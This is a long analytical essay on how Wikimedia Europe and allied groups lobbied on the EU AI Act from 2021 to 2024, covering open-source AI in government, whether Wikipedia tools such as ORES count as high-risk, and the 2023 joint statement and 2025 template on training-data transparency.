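# Wikimedia Europe and the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

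## How the AI Act was made and who spoke for Wikimedia in Brussels

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. In between, companies, governments and campaign groups lobbied over it. The Wikimedia movement, the volunteers and non-profit organisations behind Wikipedia and its sister projects, also lobbied, but on a much smaller scale.

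The Wikimedia movement has a team in Brussels that lobbies the EU institutions. Since 2023 the team has belonged to Wikimedia Europe, an association of European Wikimedia organisations. Before that, the team was called the Free Knowledge Advocacy Group EU. Most of the evidence about its work on the AI Act comes from its monitoring reports, which are regular updates on EU laws that the team sends to a public mailing list. The staff write them informally and sign with their first names. Anna Mazgal and Dimitar "Dimi" Dimitrov signed the reports in 2021 and 2022, and Dimitrov and Michele Failla signed later ones.

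### What the Act regulates

The Act's obligations depend mostly on how an AI system is used, and much less on the technology inside it. In February 2024, Dimi and Michele gave the example of a program that adds funny backgrounds to videos, which will not carry the same obligations as one that handles school admissions or helps with recruitment. *EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none.

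The AI Act makes unacceptable uses of AI illegal. According to the summary that Anna and Dimi circulated in April 2021, the Commission's draft banned social scoring by governments (rating people on their behaviour), real-time biometric recognition such as live facial recognition, and systems that manipulate people subliminally or exploit vulnerable groups such as children. The draft already included exceptions, such as allowing live facial recognition in a search for missing children or under an imminent terrorist threat. The final law also bans using biometric data to work out a person's race, sexual orientation, beliefs or trade union membership, and it still has significant exceptions for law enforcement.

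The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, and an annex lists the uses that count as high-risk. The 2021 draft covered transport, education, employment, credit scoring, welfare benefits, asylum and border control, and it let the Commission update the list. It required those responsible for a high-risk system to run a quality management system, put the product through a conformity assessment, which could be a self-assessment, keep documentation and logs, ensure human oversight and act on any risks they recognised. Anna and Dimi expected a major lobbying battle over the list and told their readers that they would look very closely at the education uses.

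A lighter set of rules concerns transparency. People must know when they are dealing with an AI system, including one that recognises emotions. The rules also cover deepfakes, which are realistic images or recordings fabricated with AI. In July 2022 Dimi and Anna singled out the debate on deepfakes as of particular interest, because Wikimedia content could be used to make them and they could become misleading sources of information.

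General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are hard to fit into a scheme based on how AI is used, and the Commission's draft had no specific rules for them. In November 2023 Dimi and Michele credited the Parliament with bringing them into the debate. That is fair for the binding rules on what the Parliament called "foundation models", but the Council's position of December 2022 had already addressed general-purpose AI systems through implementing acts, meaning detailed rules to follow later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022). Under the final law, developers of these models must keep detailed documentation, help those who deploy a model to understand its functions and limits, and provide a summary of the content they trained it on. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the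 European Union AI Act*, see this approach as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, though the way the rules were made still seems reactive, since legislators added them in the middle of the negotiations.

### From proposal to law

The Commission drafts a law of this kind. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then each agree on a position, and the three institutions negotiate a common text behind closed doors in a trilogue.

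The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Three parliamentary committees (Internal Market, Legal Affairs and Civil Liberties) competed to lead the work. More than a year later, Legal Affairs was still missing its own target for a vote. The Council agreed its position first, in early December 2022. It narrowed the definition of AI to machine learning and knowledge-based approaches, extended the ban on social scoring to private actors, and excluded national security, defence and military uses. Creative Commons' *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022) shows that observers then expected the Parliament's position in early 2023. The Parliament adopted it in June 2023, with a longer list of bans than the Commission or the Council wanted.

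The trilogue stalled over foundation models in November 2023 but produced a provisional deal on 8 December. Bird & Bird's *AI Act on track to be formally adopted* reports that the deal left many provisions open, including central ones on scope, prohibitions and high-risk uses, and that officials worked through them in technical meetings during January. Member states received a finished text on 22 January 2024. Their ambassadors approved it on 2 February and the Parliament on 13 March, by a large majority, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU AI Act*. The Council formally adopted it in May.

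The EU has since amended the Act. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, as the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records. The Parliament passed them on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* (2026). The original bans remain in effect, and from 2 December 2026 the amendments also ban "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of people without their consent. But most duties for high-risk systems will start only on 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) attributes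 the delay mainly to technical standards that were not ready.

### Who acted for Wikimedia

The idea of a Wikimedia presence in Brussels is about a decade older than the finished Act. In *Wikimedia and the (political) meaning of free knowledge*, Becker (2013), then a board member of the German Wikimedia association, argued that only the EU could effectively change the political restrictions on education and free knowledge in Europe, and wrote that an office might open soon. The Free Knowledge Advocacy Group EU joined the EU's register of lobbyists in January 2014. It was a joint effort more than an organisation. In *Wikimedia Norge + Free Knowledge Advocacy Group EU = More Free Knowledge in Europe*, Dimitrov (2016) described a team of national associations (which Wikimedia calls "chapters"), user groups and activists who had joined forces.

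On 20 July 2022, representatives of 21 European affiliates committed their organisations to founding a formal association, and on 13 January 2023 Wikimedia Europe was recognised as an international non-profit under Belgian law. By then the AI Act was almost two years into its passage. Because Wikimedia Europe was so new, anything the movement asked for in 2021 or 2022 came from the predecessor group or from a national chapter acting for itself. Wikimedia Sverige, the Swedish chapter, acted for itself in June 2021 when it submitted *Europeiska kommissionens förslag till förordning om harmoniserade regler för artificiell intelligens* (2021) to the Swedish government. The practical change was smaller than the legal one, because Mazgal and Dimitrov stayed on and Wikimedia Europe kept the old group's entry in the lobby register.

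That entry gives the best picture of the team's size. LobbyFacts' *Wikimedia Europe*, a copy of the register from May 2024, lists four full-time lobbyists, three of them with passes to the Parliament. The budget for 2022 was €217,000, of which Wikimedia Deutschland, the German chapter, contributed €140,000 by paying for staff. Wikimedia Europe grew after the main negotiations. By June 2024 it had 29 members and a budget of €542,000 for the year; its page for that year gives a total of ten staff but names only five, two of whom handled fundraising and finance. In 2025 it had 31 members, five staff and a budget of €800,000. So perhaps three or four people covered all of EU digital policy while the AI Act was under negotiation, and in January 2023 they counted about a dozen digital files in progress.

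The Wikimedia Foundation is a separate body in San Francisco that runs the servers and websites, including Wikipedia, and had a budget of about €165 million in the year to June 2023. Its register entry, in LobbyFacts' *Wikimedia Foundation*, lists three people who each spent a quarter of their time on EU lobbying. The Foundation named the Digital Services Act (the EU's rules on content moderation), the European Media Freedom Act, and proposals on child sexual abuse material and on abusive lawsuits against public participation. It did not name the AI Act, and it declared that, apart from these laws and proposals and the copyright directive, it had taken no part in other substantial EU initiatives during the previous year. It would therefore be a mistake to read the Brussels team's positions on AI as the Foundation's.

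The team also worked through alliances. The register lists membership of European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, and of COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain. Dimitrov is also vice-president of COMMUNIA, according to the association's *Dimitar Dimitrov*. Wikimedia staff may therefore have contributed to positions that legislators received under a coalition's name, though the overlap in people does not show how much.

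### How much attention the Act received

Wikimedia's public index of the monitoring reports, *EU policy/Monitor*, lists a few highlights for each issue. It has 27 entries from April 2021 to February 2024. AI is among the highlights in nine, counting one from September 2022 on AI liability, a separate proposal that the Commission withdrew in 2025. The Digital Services Act, including national measures to implement it, appears in 17, or possibly 16, because the February and March 2023 entries are identical and one looks like a copying mistake.

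The spread over time is more telling than the total. AI comes up in April, May and October 2021 and in January, February, September and October 2022. It then disappears for nine entries in a row, until November 2023. Set against the legislative calendar, the coverage looks like this:

| Stage of the AI Act | Date | Monitoring report for that month |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 21 April 2021 | AI a highlight, with a long section |
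| Council position | December 2022 | None in the index |
| Parliament position | June 2023 | No mention of the Act |
| Trilogue deal | 8 December 2023 | None in the index |
| Ambassadors' approval | 2 February 2024 | AI a highlight, with a summary of the law |
| Parliament's final vote | 13 March 2024 | AI not a highlight |

The index highlights do not show all of the work. Dimi and Michele wrote a section on the Act in January 2024, although the index does not list AI for that month. The July 2022 issue also has a short section on it, although the index describes that issue only as covering "all files". AI is also missing from the highlights for October 2023, the month of the joint statement on training data (Creative Commons, *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act*, 2023). In June 2023, however, even the full text has nothing on the AI Act, though Dimi and Michele covered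 German library e-lending and a Swiss proposal on press publishers.

In November 2023, the team explained that Wikimedia projects would not count as high-risk under the draft at the time and that Wikimedia does not develop foundation models. Dimi and Michele therefore saw themselves as participants in the conversation and expected no "direct & immediate effects". Other laws concerned Wikimedia much more directly. The Commission had designated Wikipedia a very large online platform in April 2023, which made the Foundation subject to the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act. The Media Freedom Act limited how platforms may moderate content from media companies. The Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of connected products and software, could in the team's view have seriously damaged free and open-source software.

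Dimitrov's own summaries fit this ranking. In *Wikimedia Europe monitors access to free knowledge in Brussels*, Dimitrov (2024) reviewed the "top picks" among EU files less than three weeks after the Parliament's final vote on the AI Act and did not include it. In a later article with the same title, Dimitrov (2025) explained that much of the movement's advocacy applies a "Wikipedia Test", under which a law that makes it harder for Wikipedia or similar projects to exist is a bad law. The AI Act gave little cause for alarm under that test.

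There are few traces of the team's work on the AI Act outside the monitoring reports. The Free Knowledge Advocacy Group EU's *EU policy* page of October 2021 lists AI eighth of nine files, though the order may not be a ranking, and gives the topics as liability, intellectual property in AI output and open source. The lobby register lists the "Artificial Intelligence Regulation" among the team's main files, and public consultations on AI, joint letters and emails to members of the Parliament among its activities. At least some of the consultation work predates the proposal, since the team was preparing a response on AI in April 2020. The one high-level Commission meeting on record, a video call in September 2021 with a member of Commissioner Thierry Breton's cabinet, was about the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Meetings with lower-ranking officials would not appear in that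 record. No record of a meeting with a member of the Parliament on the AI Act has been found.

The team also started a blog, wikimedia.brussels, in the same month as the Commission's proposal, and wanted it to become a source for EU policymakers. The posts the team announced in April and May 2021 covered subjects other than the proposal, including terrorist content, disinformation and vaccine patents. In May, Anna and Dimi reported that they were analysing the proposal and discussing what Wikimedia "can and should address", and they linked to an open document where readers of the mailing list could join in.

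## Early requests, 2021–2022: open-source AI in government and the limits of "high-risk"

The team had no settled view of the Commission's proposal when it came out. In April 2021 Anna and Dimi wrote that its good intentions could lead to "very sensible general rules" or "bureaucratic hell for everyone", depending on the details. They asked for no changes, and the specific criticisms in their report came from other organisations. The consumer group BEUC complained that consumers would have no simple way to enforce their rights. European Digital Rights (EDRi), the network that the team belongs to, wanted to ban predictive policing and all biometric surveillance in public places, as did the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog. Technology trade associations warned about red tape.

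The team promised to look closely at AI in education. The 2021 draft's high-risk list covered systems that decide who gets a place and systems that assess students. The 2024 text added systems that judge what level of education a person should receive and systems that monitor tests for cheating. The team's updates on the Act in January, February, July and October 2022 contain no requests about any of these, so it seems to have done little beyond monitoring the issue.

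### Open-source AI in the public sector

The first clear request came a month later, at the top of Anna and Dimi's May 2021 report: "We want to push for open source AI in the public sector". They gave no reasons, proposed no amendment, and left unclear whether they meant AI that governments build, AI that they buy, or both. In June they put off the AI Regulation until "next month", but the July report didn't mention it. The team's policy page still listed open source among its AI topics in October, so the team had not dropped the idea.

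The Swedish chapter, Wikimedia Sverige, made a much fuller case. On 21 May 2021 the Swedish government asked 129 bodies to comment on the Commission's proposal by 24 June, according to *Gemensamt remissvar EU-regler för AI*, a shared document in which the network Civic Tech Sweden tried to organise a joint reply. Wikimedia Sverige preferred to write its own reply, offered its draft for others to copy from, and submitted it on 11 June.

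Wikimedia Sverige supported two transparency rules in the draft. One required high-risk systems to be clear enough for the organisations using them to understand the output, and the other required people to know when they are dealing with AI. The chapter wanted the rules to go further for publicly funded systems, because these can deeply affect people's lives and their rights to dignity and social protection. It argued that citizens have a basic right to understand how these systems work and that open source is the only reliable way to secure that right, so the algorithms would have to be open too. Because privacy might make it impossible to release the data, the chapter asked for some other mechanism to ensure proper scrutiny.

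The request becomes stronger later in the submission. In the summary, open source "should" be the starting point for publicly funded systems, but later the source code of any software that authorities use or finance "must" be open, which would include off-the-shelf commercial products. The claim that open source is the only reliable way also seems too strong to me as it stands, because a machine-learning system's behaviour depends heavily on its training data, so published code may explain little about a particular decision.

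Others made similar arguments. Theben, Gunderson and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and limits of an open source approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a study for a European Parliament committee, listed greater transparency and easier auditing among the advantages of open source. Sander and Ceballos (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Free Software*, applied the Free Software Foundation Europe's slogan "Public Money? Public Code!" to AI regulation. The Brussels team may have had the same reasons, but the detailed argument came from Wikimedia Sverige.

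The final Act does not oblige any government to use, buy or publish open-source AI, partly because of the kind of law it is. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski, 2026) describes a core built on European product safety rules, and the Austrian regulator RTR notes that the Act covers the public and private sectors alike. Such a law requires a system to be safe enough for its purpose, and the licence matters mainly where it lightens a developer's duties. Even the national authorities that enforce the Act can see a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to check compliance and other checks have proved insufficient (Article 74), and they must keep it confidential (Article 78).

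In January 2022 Dimi and Anna reported a Commission decision that software produced by or for the Commission would be open source and freely reusable. This was the closest thing to a success in this period, though it was not part of the Act and does not bind national governments. The team did not connect the decision to its request on AI.

### What public bodies must disclose instead

Public bodies do not have to publish the code of the high-risk AI they use, but Article 27 requires them to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. The assessment must cover how and for how long the body will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how humans will oversee it and what the body will do if something goes wrong. Private organisations that provide public services have the same duty.

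Under Article 49, public authorities must also register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database and include a summary of the impact assessment. The developer's own entry gives the system's purpose and a short description of its data and operating logic. A citizen should therefore be able to find out that a welfare office uses a particular system and roughly how it works. But entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see, and Wikimedia Sverige's argument about fundamental rights applies especially strongly in those areas. The 2026 amendments also postponed the impact assessments, among other duties.

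These rules are much closer to what a separate coalition of 114 civil society organisations requested on 30 November 2021 in *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*. The coalition objected that the Commission's draft put most duties on developers, although much of the risk comes from how organisations use a system. It wanted every user of a high-risk system to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights and register each deployment. Legislators adopted narrower versions of both duties. The impact assessment covers public bodies and services, credit scoring, and life and health insurance, while only public authorities must register deployments.

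No Wikimedia organisation signed the statement. Sources differ on the number of signatories (114 in the text, 120 in the attached list and 115 in Statewatch's *EU*, a news item with another copy), but neither list includes a Wikimedia body. EDRi helped to draft the statement and signed it, and in September 2021 Anna and Dimi had mentioned following another law, on electronic privacy, through EDRi's work. But EDRi membership is weak evidence of support for a particular text, and other members, such as Bits of Freedom and the Panoptykon Foundation, signed under their own names. The team's November 2021 report does not mention the statement, and the missing signature could reflect disagreement or just a lack of time.

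In February 2021, before the Act was proposed, the team described EDRi's "Reclaim your Face" campaign as the work of its partners and said it was watching the subject of facial recognition. The team took no position on the subject in its January and February 2022 reports. The final Act's ban on live facial recognition therefore does not count as one of the team's requests.

### Bias, voice recordings and the case for a new law

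Wikimedia Sverige also raised issues from its experience with machine learning. One experimental tool suggested section headings to people starting a Wikipedia article. It put "career" first for biographies of men and "family" first for biographies of women, because it had learned from existing Wikipedia biographies. The chapter wanted developers to counter such bias but worried about legislation going too far, so it suggested that AI developers have a duty of due diligence, meaning reasonable care. The final Act has no general duty of this kind. Its requirement to examine data for bias, in Article 10, covers only high-risk systems, which do not include a tool that suggests headings.

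Another request concerned Wikispeech, a text-to-speech project for the software behind Wikipedia. Volunteers were to record their voices to help build new synthetic ones, including for languages too small to interest companies. But EU data-protection law lets people withdraw consent and have their data erased, and the chapter had stopped collecting new recordings because it feared that a single withdrawal could undermine the whole system. It proposed that the AI Act treat speech data as compliant with that law as long as nobody could request the individual recordings. Legislators did not add such a clause, and Article 2 leaves data-protection law intact.

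The chapter also doubted that the EU needed a separate AI law. It thought updating existing rules, such as the product liability directive, could have achieved much of the same result. In 2024 the EU extended that directive to software, in addition to adopting the AI Act.

### Standards and deepfakes

The Brussels team's other comments from 2022 were observations rather than requests. In October it explained that the Act would rely heavily on industry standards. The law sets general requirements, for example on data quality and human oversight, and standards bodies work out the technical details. A company that follows an official standard for a high-risk system can then presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The team reported, without saying whether it agreed, that some legislators and other stakeholders feared industry would end up deciding ethical questions to suit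 its business interests.

The 114 civil society organisations asked for standards to cover only technical matters, for legislators to decide issues such as bias, and for civil society to have a real part in writing the standards. Article 40 of the final Act keeps the original approach, including for bias. Article 67 gives civil society seats on an advisory forum, but industry and the standards bodies also have seats. The team had named the standards body ETSI as an example, though in 2023 the Commission gave the main task to two others, CEN and CENELEC. Their standards were not ready when the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

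In July 2022, Dimi and Anna repeated the concern about deepfakes and Wikimedia content that the team had first raised in February, but they proposed no wording. The Commission's draft already required people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose it, and Article 50 of the final Act keeps that duty. The rule covers fakes of objects, places and events as well as of people. For evidently artistic or satirical work, a discreet disclosure is enough. Article 50 also requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated.

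If a marketing agency turns a politician's portrait from Wikimedia Commons, the movement's media library, into a fake video, the agency has to disclose that the video is fake. The photographer and the site hosting the original have no duty under this rule, because it depends on what someone makes, not on where the source material came from. The rule offers less protection against fakes uploaded to Commons, because it does not cover people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, which probably includes most volunteers. Machine-readable marks could help editors spot such files if the marks survive cropping and conversion.

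### Are Wikipedia's own tools high-risk?

Wikimedia was most directly affected by whether the Act would regulate its own tools. In January 2022 Dimi and Anna were trying to work out which duties would apply to an "anti-vandalism" bot that volunteers write and maintain. By February the team thought none of the new obligations covered the AI tools Wikimedia editors and staff were using. In October it said more narrowly that the movement's machine-learning tools were not currently high-risk, and warned that this could change while the Parliament and the Council rewrote the definitions.

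The warning was reasonable, because in June 2023 the Parliament voted to add the recommendation systems of very large social media platforms to the high-risk list. Wikipedia was by then a very large online platform, though it would have had a good argument that it is not social media. Negotiators dropped the addition in the trilogue. The final list has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. In February 2024 Dimi and Michele concluded that none of the AI systems used by or on Wikimedia projects appeared to be high-risk.

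ORES, a service the Wikimedia Foundation announced in late 2015, is a useful test of that conclusion. It was trained on Wikipedians' assessments of edits and articles and estimates the probability that an edit is damaging, as Techdirt explained. More than 26,000 editors had switched on its review tool before the tool became a default feature, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Announcing the Scoring Platform team*. The Foundation has since moved this kind of scoring to a newer service, but the legal analysis is the same.

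ORES is an AI system under the Act. The definition covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions (Future of Life Institute, *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?*, 2025). None of the Act's bans applies. The closest is the ban on social scoring, but ORES rates edits, not people's general behaviour.

A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside safety checks under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. ORES is neither. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed under one of eight areas. The listed education uses concern admitting, assessing and monitoring learners, rather than providing an encyclopedia. Employment covers systems that evaluate workers, but volunteer editors have no employment or similar contract with Wikipedia. The remaining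 areas are even less relevant to ORES, so it is not high-risk.

ORES is outside the high-risk category because its use is not on the AI Act's list. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* points out that ORES itself makes no edits and that editors decide what to do with its scores. This human control would affect its classification only if its use were listed. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) sets out four exemptions, including narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work, which apply only to systems with a listed use. A bot that reverts vandalism without waiting for a human would not be high-risk either, although if it also sent messages to editors, its developer might have to make clear that they came from a machine.

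The same model would become high-risk if a university used it to grade students who write Wikipedia articles for a course. The draft guidelines contrast grading university students with informal learning. Under Article 25, the university would also take on the developer's duties, because it would have given the system a new, high-risk purpose.

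## Training data and copyright: the joint statement of October 2023

Wikimedia's own tools stayed outside the AI Act's main duties, but developers train language models on Wikipedia's text. In 2023 the Parliament wanted those developers to account for the copyrighted works they use. Wikimedia Europe and two allies asked for changes to that duty in a joint statement on 23 October 2023, which is Wikimedia Europe's best-documented intervention on the Act.

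### The Parliament's clause and the copyright rules behind it

The clause applied to companies that provide foundation models for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, quotes the wording that two parliamentary committees agreed in May, which would require these companies to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law". The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Creative Commons' *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* (2023). Bitkom, the German digital industry association, which wanted to keep copyright provisions out altogether, pointed out in *AI Act Trilogue Negotiations on requirements referring to copyright* that they had played no part in the debate on the Act until then.

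The clause would have been hard to comply with because copyright arises automatically when someone creates an original work, and no complete register exists. A developer that copies billions of web pages would have to work out which ones contain protected works and which contain only facts or texts whose copyright has expired. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* called a draft of the duty "impossible to comply with".

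EU law has no general defence like American "fair use", so a developer who copies protected works without permission needs a specific exception. The 2019 copyright directive provides two for text and data mining, automated analysis that looks for information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and rightsholders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that right, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website.

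COMMUNIA's *Policy paper #15 on using copyrighted works for teaching the machine*, from April 2023, argued that these exceptions cover the training of generative models and that the EU should keep them. Nobody actively manages the rights to many works, so developers could not use those works if they needed permission for each one. But an opt-out is of little use if creators cannot find out whether developers respect it, so COMMUNIA also wanted developers to disclose all their training material, without an undue burden. The joint statement six months later proposed the same exchange, in which developers keep the exceptions and in return disclose more of what they use.

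### Who signed, and who wrote it

Creative Commons and Wikimedia Europe joined COMMUNIA in signing its *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* (2023). Creative Commons writes standard licences that let people share their work on set conditions, such as crediting the author. Wikipedia's articles use one of these licences. The three organisations share an interest in copyright law that allows reuse through free licences or exceptions.

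Wikimedia and COMMUNIA had worked together on AI before. Bogataj Jančič and Dreyling (2020) wrote *Comments on the Draft Issues Paper on Intellectual Property and Artificial Intelligence* for COMMUNIA and Wikimedia Deutschland as a submission to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. They said that new rights over data were neither justified nor necessary. They suspected that extra protection would strengthen the large platforms and make it harder for competitors to enter the market. They also objected to companies using intellectual property to justify keeping their algorithms secret.

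Wikimedia Europe seems to have been more a supporter of the 2023 statement than its author. Creative Commons said it had worked with COMMUNIA to summarise their views and that other organisations had signed. Dimitrov was vice-president of COMMUNIA, so he may have had a hand in the text. Dimi and Michele's monitoring report for that month did not mention the statement, and it brought up the AI Act only as one of four laws that deal with liability for software. Dimitrov listed the three files he was working on most that autumn as the Media Freedom Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the proposal on child sexual abuse material. The statement is good evidence of what Wikimedia Europe wanted, but it does little to show that the organisation spent much time pursuing it.

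The timing also limited what the statement could do, as it appeared one day before the trilogue meeting of 24 October. The signatories were partly reacting to ideas already under discussion. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, had suggested that developers show how they comply with copyright law, including the opt-out. The signatories welcomed this, asked for several changes or clarifications on training data, and separately wanted lighter burdens for small, non-commercial and open-source developers.

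### The rightsholders' case

Authors, publishers and producers were lobbying the same negotiators and wanted far more detail. On 19 October, federations of writers, publishers and booksellers accused AI developers of illegally using millions of books without permission, as Akin Gump's *Writers Plead for Transparency Obligations on Generative AI* (2023) reports.

GESAC's *AI Act and use of copyright-protected content in AI systems* sets out the demands of a coalition of twelve organisations. GESAC is the European group of authors' societies, which manage copyright for composers, writers and artists. The coalition wanted developers to keep detailed records of the protected works they use and the basis on which they accessed each one, and to make these records available to rightsholders. If a developer failed to keep them, the coalition wanted the law to presume that it had used the material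 in question. The coalition also wanted the duty to apply wherever the training took place, to prevent what it called "AI laundering".

Journalists and press publishers went further in a letter to the negotiators, *Putting an end to AI black boxes, unmitigated harms and unfair exploitation* (Schroeder, Konteas and van Wijk, 2023). They thought the Parliament's clause was justified but unclear and hard to implement, and that a simple summary would not tell rightsholders whether a developer had used their content. They proposed that AI systems "automatically record" everything fed into them. They argued that this would not change copyright law, because rightsholders already had the right to opt out but could not check whether anyone had respected it without this information. GESAC (2023) added that AI services already record their inputs for their own purposes, so the extra burden would be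 small.

The two sides were closer than their language suggests. The press organisations also wanted records of all content, and both sides saw transparency as a way to make the opt-out work, but they disagreed about the level of detail. The joint statement's signatories argued that developers should not have to list every item, because such a list would be impractical and unnecessary for checking compliance with the opt-out.

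That argument is fairly convincing for websites but much less so for books. A newspaper that blocks AI crawlers can learn a lot from a list of the sites a developer copied and the opt-out signals it respects. But a developer that downloads a pirated collection of books may never visit the site where a novelist has posted an opt-out, and only a record of titles would show that her novel was in the collection. Article 4 covers only works the developer can lawfully access, so the novelist has a legitimate reason to want to know.

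### What the negotiators adopted

Article 53 of the final law contains two duties on this subject, which the 2026 amendments did not change. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs. Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following a template from the AI Office, the Commission's new unit for general-purpose AI. Recitals 105 to 108, part of the Act's introductory text, explain how to read these duties but do not create new ones.

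The request for transparency about all training data clearly succeeded. Point (d) refers to content in general, and recital 107 treats copyrighted text and data as one part of it. The duty therefore covers nineteenth-century novels and the facts in Wikidata, Wikimedia's freely reusable database, as well as new novels. In early November COMMUNIA credited the Spanish presidency with removing the restriction to copyrighted material.

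In the Brussels team's February 2024 report on the result, Dimi and Michele wrongly told readers that developers would have to summarise "the copyrighted material used to train the models". The limit to copyrighted material comes from the Parliament's 2023 clause and is not in the adopted text. They were right that copyrighted material in practice includes freely licensed content, since a free licence does not take a work out of copyright. They also joked that the summary requirement was the only place where the law mentioned copyright, but the duty to have a copyright policy appears directly above it. Anyone who relied on the report would have missed that Wikimedia Europe had obtained one of the main things it asked for in the joint statement.

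The negotiators also left the text-and-data-mining exceptions intact, as the signatories had asked. Recital 105 repeats the existing rule that developers need permission to mine a work once its owner has opted out, unless the mining is for scientific research.

Recital 106, however, applies the copyright policy to every provider that places a model on the EU market, regardless of where it trained the model. Its stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by training under weaker copyright standards. This is close to what the rightsholders wanted, and the organisations behind the joint statement disliked it. In December 2023, Creative Commons' *On Openness & Copyright, EU AI Act Final Version* warned that the most restrictive rules could become a global standard and that developers might face legal risk just by putting a model on a website that Europeans can visit.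 COMMUNIA did not see how the EU could apply its copyright law to copying in other countries without an international agreement. A year later, Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2024) still described the issue as particularly controversial.

The signatories had supported a duty for developers to disclose the copyright policies they follow during training. Point (c) requires developers to have such a policy but not to publish it. If a company does not publish its policy, a photographer cannot use it to find out which opt-out signals the company respects.

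The signatories did better on the listing of individual works. Under recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for example by naming the main datasets and describing other sources in prose. Under recital 108, the AI Office checks whether a provider has met its obligations but does not assess the training data work by work. Creative Commons thought it might be enough for a developer to state that it had used web data from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The law also leaves out the presumption of use that rightsholders had proposed.

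The signatories had also asked the negotiators to clarify what a "detailed summary" meant, with less success. COMMUNIA wanted to replace the phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" with concrete requirements, including a list of the websites and other sources a developer had copied from and a list of the opt-out protocols it had followed. The negotiators kept the phrase and left most of the clarification to the AI Office.

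That at least answered the last request, for "an independent and accountable entity, such as the foreseen AI Office", to work out the process. The office's independence is debatable, since it belongs to the Commission, a political body. But the signatories themselves gave it as an example, so it would be unfair to call the request unmet.

Both camps welcomed the deal. COMMUNIA thought it struck a good balance between what was technically feasible and legally necessary, but still wanted some form of controlled access to non-public datasets. Banks (2023), in *EU policymakers reach agreement on the AI Act*, reported that GESAC welcomed the recognition that providers need to comply with EU copyright law and minimum transparency obligations. Both could be pleased partly because nobody yet knew how much detail the template would require.

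### The 2025 template

The Commission answered that question on 24 July 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training and all types of data, whether or not anyone holds rights in them. The level of detail depends on where the data came from:

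| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for what type of content |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Websites copied by its own crawlers | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
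| User data | Whether it used such data, and which of its services the data came from |

A developer must also give the total amount of each type of data, but only within broad ranges. For text, the middle range is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

Whether a company has to name Wikipedia can depend on how it obtained the text. If its crawler copies Wikipedia's pages directly, wikipedia.org will very probably be among the top 10% of domains, which the company has to name. If it instead downloads the ready-made copies that Wikimedia offers, they count as a public dataset, which the company must name only if the dataset makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. If the company also uses several snapshots of Common Crawl, Wikipedia's text could easily fall below that threshold and be covered only by a general description.

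The template settles most of the questions that the joint statement raised. It does not require details of individual works, because the Commission concluded that this would go beyond a "summary". Developers must describe the measures they take to respect opt-outs, including the protocols they follow. This provides much of what point (c) leaves out, although the Commission only encourages developers to publish a summary of their copyright policy. For websites not on the list, it only recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular domain.

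In IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), 40 organisations called the claim that the template would deliver sufficient transparency untrue and "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives". The recital says that the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights, so they had a point about its purpose. But the same recital rules out much of the technical detail they wanted, and the Commission could hardly have used it to demand a full record of works.

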